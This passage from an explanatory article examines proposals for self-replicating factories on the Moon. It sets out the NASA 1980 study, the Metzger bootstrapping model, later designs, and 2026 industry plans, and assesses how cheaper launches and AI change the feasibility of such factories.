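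Scaling the roof to match the power widens the range for the factory's mass to 47 to 272 tonnes. A factory that makes 100 tonnes in a working year would then need 0.5 to 2.7 working years to produce its own mass. Because it stops at night, that is about one to five and a half calendar years. The team's figures are therefore consistent with a doubling time of two calendar years, but also with one of more than five.

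The study's growth table assumes that each factory builds its own copy, which gives 512 factories after 20 calendar years, including two years to set up the first factory. It also gives a faster version in which all the factories work together on one copy at a time, so each copy starts helping sooner and the total reaches about 12,400. Neither version accounts for breakdowns. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who published the same design separately, call the design a proof of principle.

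Later accounts disagree about how much the factory would have imported. Metzger writes that the design had only 80 per cent closure, which would mean 20 tonnes of imports for every 100-tonne copy. Freitas and Merkle say the team aimed for 100 per cent closure in materials, parts and energy, and that the figure of 90 to 96 per cent came from earlier studies. The plan in the original report includes a chip plant, which supports Freitas and Merkle on the aim. But the team never listed every part in the factory, so nobody knows how much closure the design would have achieved.

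Reaching the last few per cent of closure would require most of the digging. The team tried three mixes of materials, and processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product was enough for over 90 per cent closure in all of them. For one of these, the American industrial mix, full closure needs almost 3,000 kilograms. The team concluded that importing the last 5 to 10 per cent might be cheaper. That is sensible for the first few copies, but by the tenth doubling a 5 per cent share comes to more than 5,000 tonnes.

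NASA's new leadership chose not to fund the plan, and the agency never built even the first demonstration, a robot that assembles another from supplied parts.

### Starting with crude machines

Metzger and colleagues would avoid landing 100 tonnes at once. Their first set of machines has five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three remotely controlled humanoid robots, along with power equipment. The set makes about 4 kilograms of parts an hour. The researchers compare the first, crude machines it builds to those of the 1700s and expect the sixth generation to need nothing from Earth.

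The researchers modeled this in a spreadsheet. In the slower of their two main cases, rockets land 12 tonnes in total and the industry ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. In the faster case, rockets land 41 tonnes and the industry ends up with 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots. The generations are two years apart, so the whole sequence takes about 12 years. Slower assembly could add six to eight years, which fits the paper's overall figure of about 20. In a later summary, Metzger puts the larger industry's mass at 100,000 tonnes, but he may have confused it with the number of robots.

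The result depends heavily on how fast the machines make parts. The main cases assume that each printer makes 0.5 kilograms an hour, but commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At that speed, each generation could take up to ten years. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting most parts in them, which should be much faster. Printers have also improved, and Shubov lists an electron-beam machine that deposits 3 to 9 kilograms of metal an hour. Such machines work in a vacuum, which the Moon already has, so printing speed now looks like one of the easier problems.

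Sunlight matters almost as much. The model places the industry near a pole, where it can run 70 per cent of the time. If it ran only 40 per cent of the time, as is typical of sites nearer the equator, the final industry would be less than a tenth as large. If the robots worked three times more slowly, the mass landed would rise from 41 to 83 tonnes, because more robots would have to come from Earth in the early years.

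The energy figures look optimistic. The first set uses 64 kilowatts to make 4 kilograms of parts an hour, or 58 megajoules per kilogram, about a ninth of the NASA team's figure. Mirrors would add some heat, and crude alloys need less refining, but these may not explain the whole difference. If the NASA figure is right, the first set would make less than half a kilogram an hour until it had more power.

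Metzger and colleagues partly allow for breakdowns by retiring most machines at the end of each two-year generation. The model doesn't include early failures that stop other machines, such as the loss of the only metal refinery. Metzger later warned that the model might be "far too simplistic" if hardware fails with no people there to fix it, and recommended starting beside a crewed outpost. He cites an estimate of $88 billion for an outpost that mines ice, far more than it would cost to launch 12 tonnes of machinery.

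### Factories for solar power and settlement

Popular Science's *Solar Panels Grown On The Moon Could Power The Earth* describes a proposal by Justin Lewis-Weber, then a high-school student in California, for a lunar factory that would copy itself and then make solar power satellites. The satellites would beam energy to Earth, and he argued that they could undercut fossil fuels by a factor of about 10,000.

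A saving that large is possible only if imports are almost zero. The first factory's cost per panel falls as more panels are made, but the cost of imported parts stays the same for every panel. At $100 million per tonne delivered, importing 1 per cent of a panel's mass adds $1,000 per kilogram of panel. For a panel system that supplies 130 watts per kilogram, that is almost $8 per watt, compared with well under a dollar per watt for ordinary panels sold on Earth. Nobody has tested a machine that could make the panels without imports, let alone copy itself.

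Shubov considers a fully automatic factory beyond current technology and proposes a "guided" one. It would make simple parts locally, get its most complicated machines from Earth, and double its mass and power without making exact copies of itself. People would run it remotely if it were on the Moon, and astronauts would run it on site anywhere farther away. Shubov expects the setup to take about ten years.

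This is more realistic about what machines can do alone, but the workers would also have to come from Earth. The number of astronauts would almost double each time the factory did, reaching tens of thousands after 10 to 12 doublings. By then Shubov expects the colony to have several million tonnes of equipment and 20 to 50 gigawatts of power. To reach that size in 10 to 12 doublings, it would have to start with well over 1,000 tonnes and 12 to 20 megawatts, about ten times as much as NASA's seed. Shubov does not give a design for such a seed, and he estimates that designing the machinery that shapes and assembles parts could take hundreds of thousands of person-years.

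*Self-Replicating Machines are the only means through which to spread* (Ellery, 2021) starts much smaller, with a single 10-tonne factory that becomes more than 1.5 million factories in 13 generations. The number is correct if every factory builds two copies per generation and none fails. Together they would have a mass of about 16 million tonnes, so importing even 1 per cent of that would take 160,000 tonnes. The later version of the design has a 20-tonne module that needs 2 megawatts. At 130 watts per kilogram, its solar power system would have a mass of about 15 tonnes. If the 20 tonnes include the power system, only about 5 tonnes are left for all the other equipment.

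### Help from a distance

How quickly people can help a factory depends on where it is. A radio signal's round-trip time is twice the distance to the factory divided by the speed of light. The table also shows the total waiting time for a repair in which an operator must look at a picture and send a command 100 times.

| Place | Signal there and back | Waiting time for 100 rounds | Chance to launch | Typical journey |
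|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 2.5 seconds | 4 minutes | Many times a month | 3–5 days |
| Mars | 6–45 minutes | 10–75 hours | Every 26 months | 6–10 months |
| Main asteroid belt | 20–70 minutes | 33–117 hours | Every 14–17 months for a given asteroid | 1–6 years |

The delay is a minor nuisance on the Moon, but freeing a jammed drill on Mars could take days even if every command worked.

Infrequent launches also make imports harder to manage. If a factory on Mars doubled every year, it would grow to about 4.5 times its size between launch opportunities. At 96 per cent closure, each delivery would have to include parts equal to 14 per cent of the factory's mass at that point, so each delivery would be about 4.5 times larger than the last. If a crucial part broke just after a launch opportunity closed, the replacement could take almost three years to arrive. The factory would therefore need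 large stocks of spares, and planners would have to choose them without knowing which parts would break.

Distances between deposits matter too. The Moon's ice is near the poles, while its best titanium ores are in the maria, mostly at lower latitudes. The pole is about 2,700 kilometres from the equator. A truck driving nonstop at 10 kilometres an hour would take 11 days to make the trip, which is most of the Moon's two weeks of daylight. For comparison, NASA's Opportunity rover covered 45 kilometres in 14 years on Mars. A lunar industry spread over several sites would need roads, faster vehicles or small rockets, all of which add to the mass it must copy.

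Moving between asteroids takes months or years, and often a lot of propellant. Metzger and colleagues plan to send 72 tonnes of machinery from the Moon to the asteroid belt with about 1,400 tonnes of hydrogen and oxygen. Electric engines use much less. Shubov calculates that they would need about 0.26 kilograms of propellant per kilogram delivered for a comparable change in speed. But electric engines need large power systems and usually take longer.

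### Current plans for lunar industry

SpaceX has announced the most ambitious plans. In February 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company had shifted its focus from Mars to a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which he thought it could achieve in under ten years. One of his reasons was that rockets can leave for the Moon far more often than for Mars. In August, Musk told investors that the company planned to build satellite factories there, after a quarter in which its launch business lost $542 million, Kovac reports in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*. Musk said the plan was "going to happen," according to *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*.

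The satellites would carry AI computers, and Musk has talked about launching them from the lunar surface with an electromagnetic catapult. But AI satellites are especially hard to make from lunar soil, because they are mostly solar cells, radiators and advanced chips. A factory could make the radiators and frames first and import the chips. It would then need more imported parts as it grew, so it would not be a self-replicator. SpaceX has not published a parts list, closure ratio or copying time for such a factory.

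NASA wants a base where astronauts can stay for long periods. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* that SpaceX will compete for $10 billion in NASA contracts to build it. A base could provide the troubleshooting that Metzger considers so valuable, along with power, landing pads and regular deliveries. NASA has not announced plans for a factory that copies itself.

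Blue Origin is developing landers and Blue Alchemist, a process for making solar cells and wire from lunar soil. The process could supply some of a factory's materials, but the company has not demonstrated machines that would turn those materials into more Blue Alchemist plants.

China plans a research station near the Moon's south pole with Russia and other partners. Its Chang'e-8 mission, due near the end of the decade, is to test using local materials, including soil for bricks. In 2025 Chinese researchers presented a machine that melts simulated lunar soil into bricks with sunlight carried through optical fibres. Bricks would be useful for roads and shelters, but they are among the easiest products for a factory to make.

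By early December 2026, no Starship had landed on the Moon, and no machine had made a part there. An Apollo lander weighed only seven or eight tonnes at touchdown, most of it the lander itself, so four Apollo missions would have delivered far less than the roughly 100 tonnes the NASA team of 1980 estimated. Starship would be the first vehicle able to deliver the whole 100-tonne seed in one trip.

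### Have cheap rockets and better AI changed the outlook?

Launches have become much cheaper since the first designs. Metzger and colleagues used a typical price of $10,000 per kilogram to low Earth orbit, and Shubov gives $1,400 for SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. At the lower price, a factory can import seven times as much for the same money, enough for almost three more doublings. Another tenfold drop would pay for a little over three more. Cheap launches therefore help most at the start, when a project can afford to send spare machines, heavier and tougher designs, and people to fix them.

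Better closure has a larger effect. Raising it from 96 to 99.9 per cent cuts imports by a factor of 40, enough for more than five extra doublings, and full closure would remove the limit set by imports. But most of that improvement has to come from making motors, sensors and eventually chips on the Moon, and cheap rockets help with that only by delivering the equipment.

AI has probably changed the outlook more than rockets have, because AI models could now replace most of the remote operators that older plans needed. The models could also reduce breakdowns by detecting a worn bearing early, and could work around a broken part, as Curiosity's engineers did.

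However, Metzger and colleagues relied on a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to master basic handling by 2020 and abstract reasoning around 2050. Instead, AI models became good at reasoning first, and robots in 2026 still struggle to load a dishwasher. A lunar factory needs both skills, and its robots would have to work in dust, vacuum and extreme temperatures.

AI also can't change how much copper is in the soil or how much energy it takes to melt rock. It might find designs that avoid copper or reuse the heat, but the factory would still have to build and test them.

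There is therefore a strong case that the outlook has changed for a factory of a few thousand tonnes that imports its chips and gets help from people. The case is much weaker for a factory that keeps doubling without imports, because nobody has measured the build rate or the loss rate that its growth depends on. A small furnace, a printer and a repair robot that spent a year on the Moon making their own replacement parts would provide the first measurements of both.
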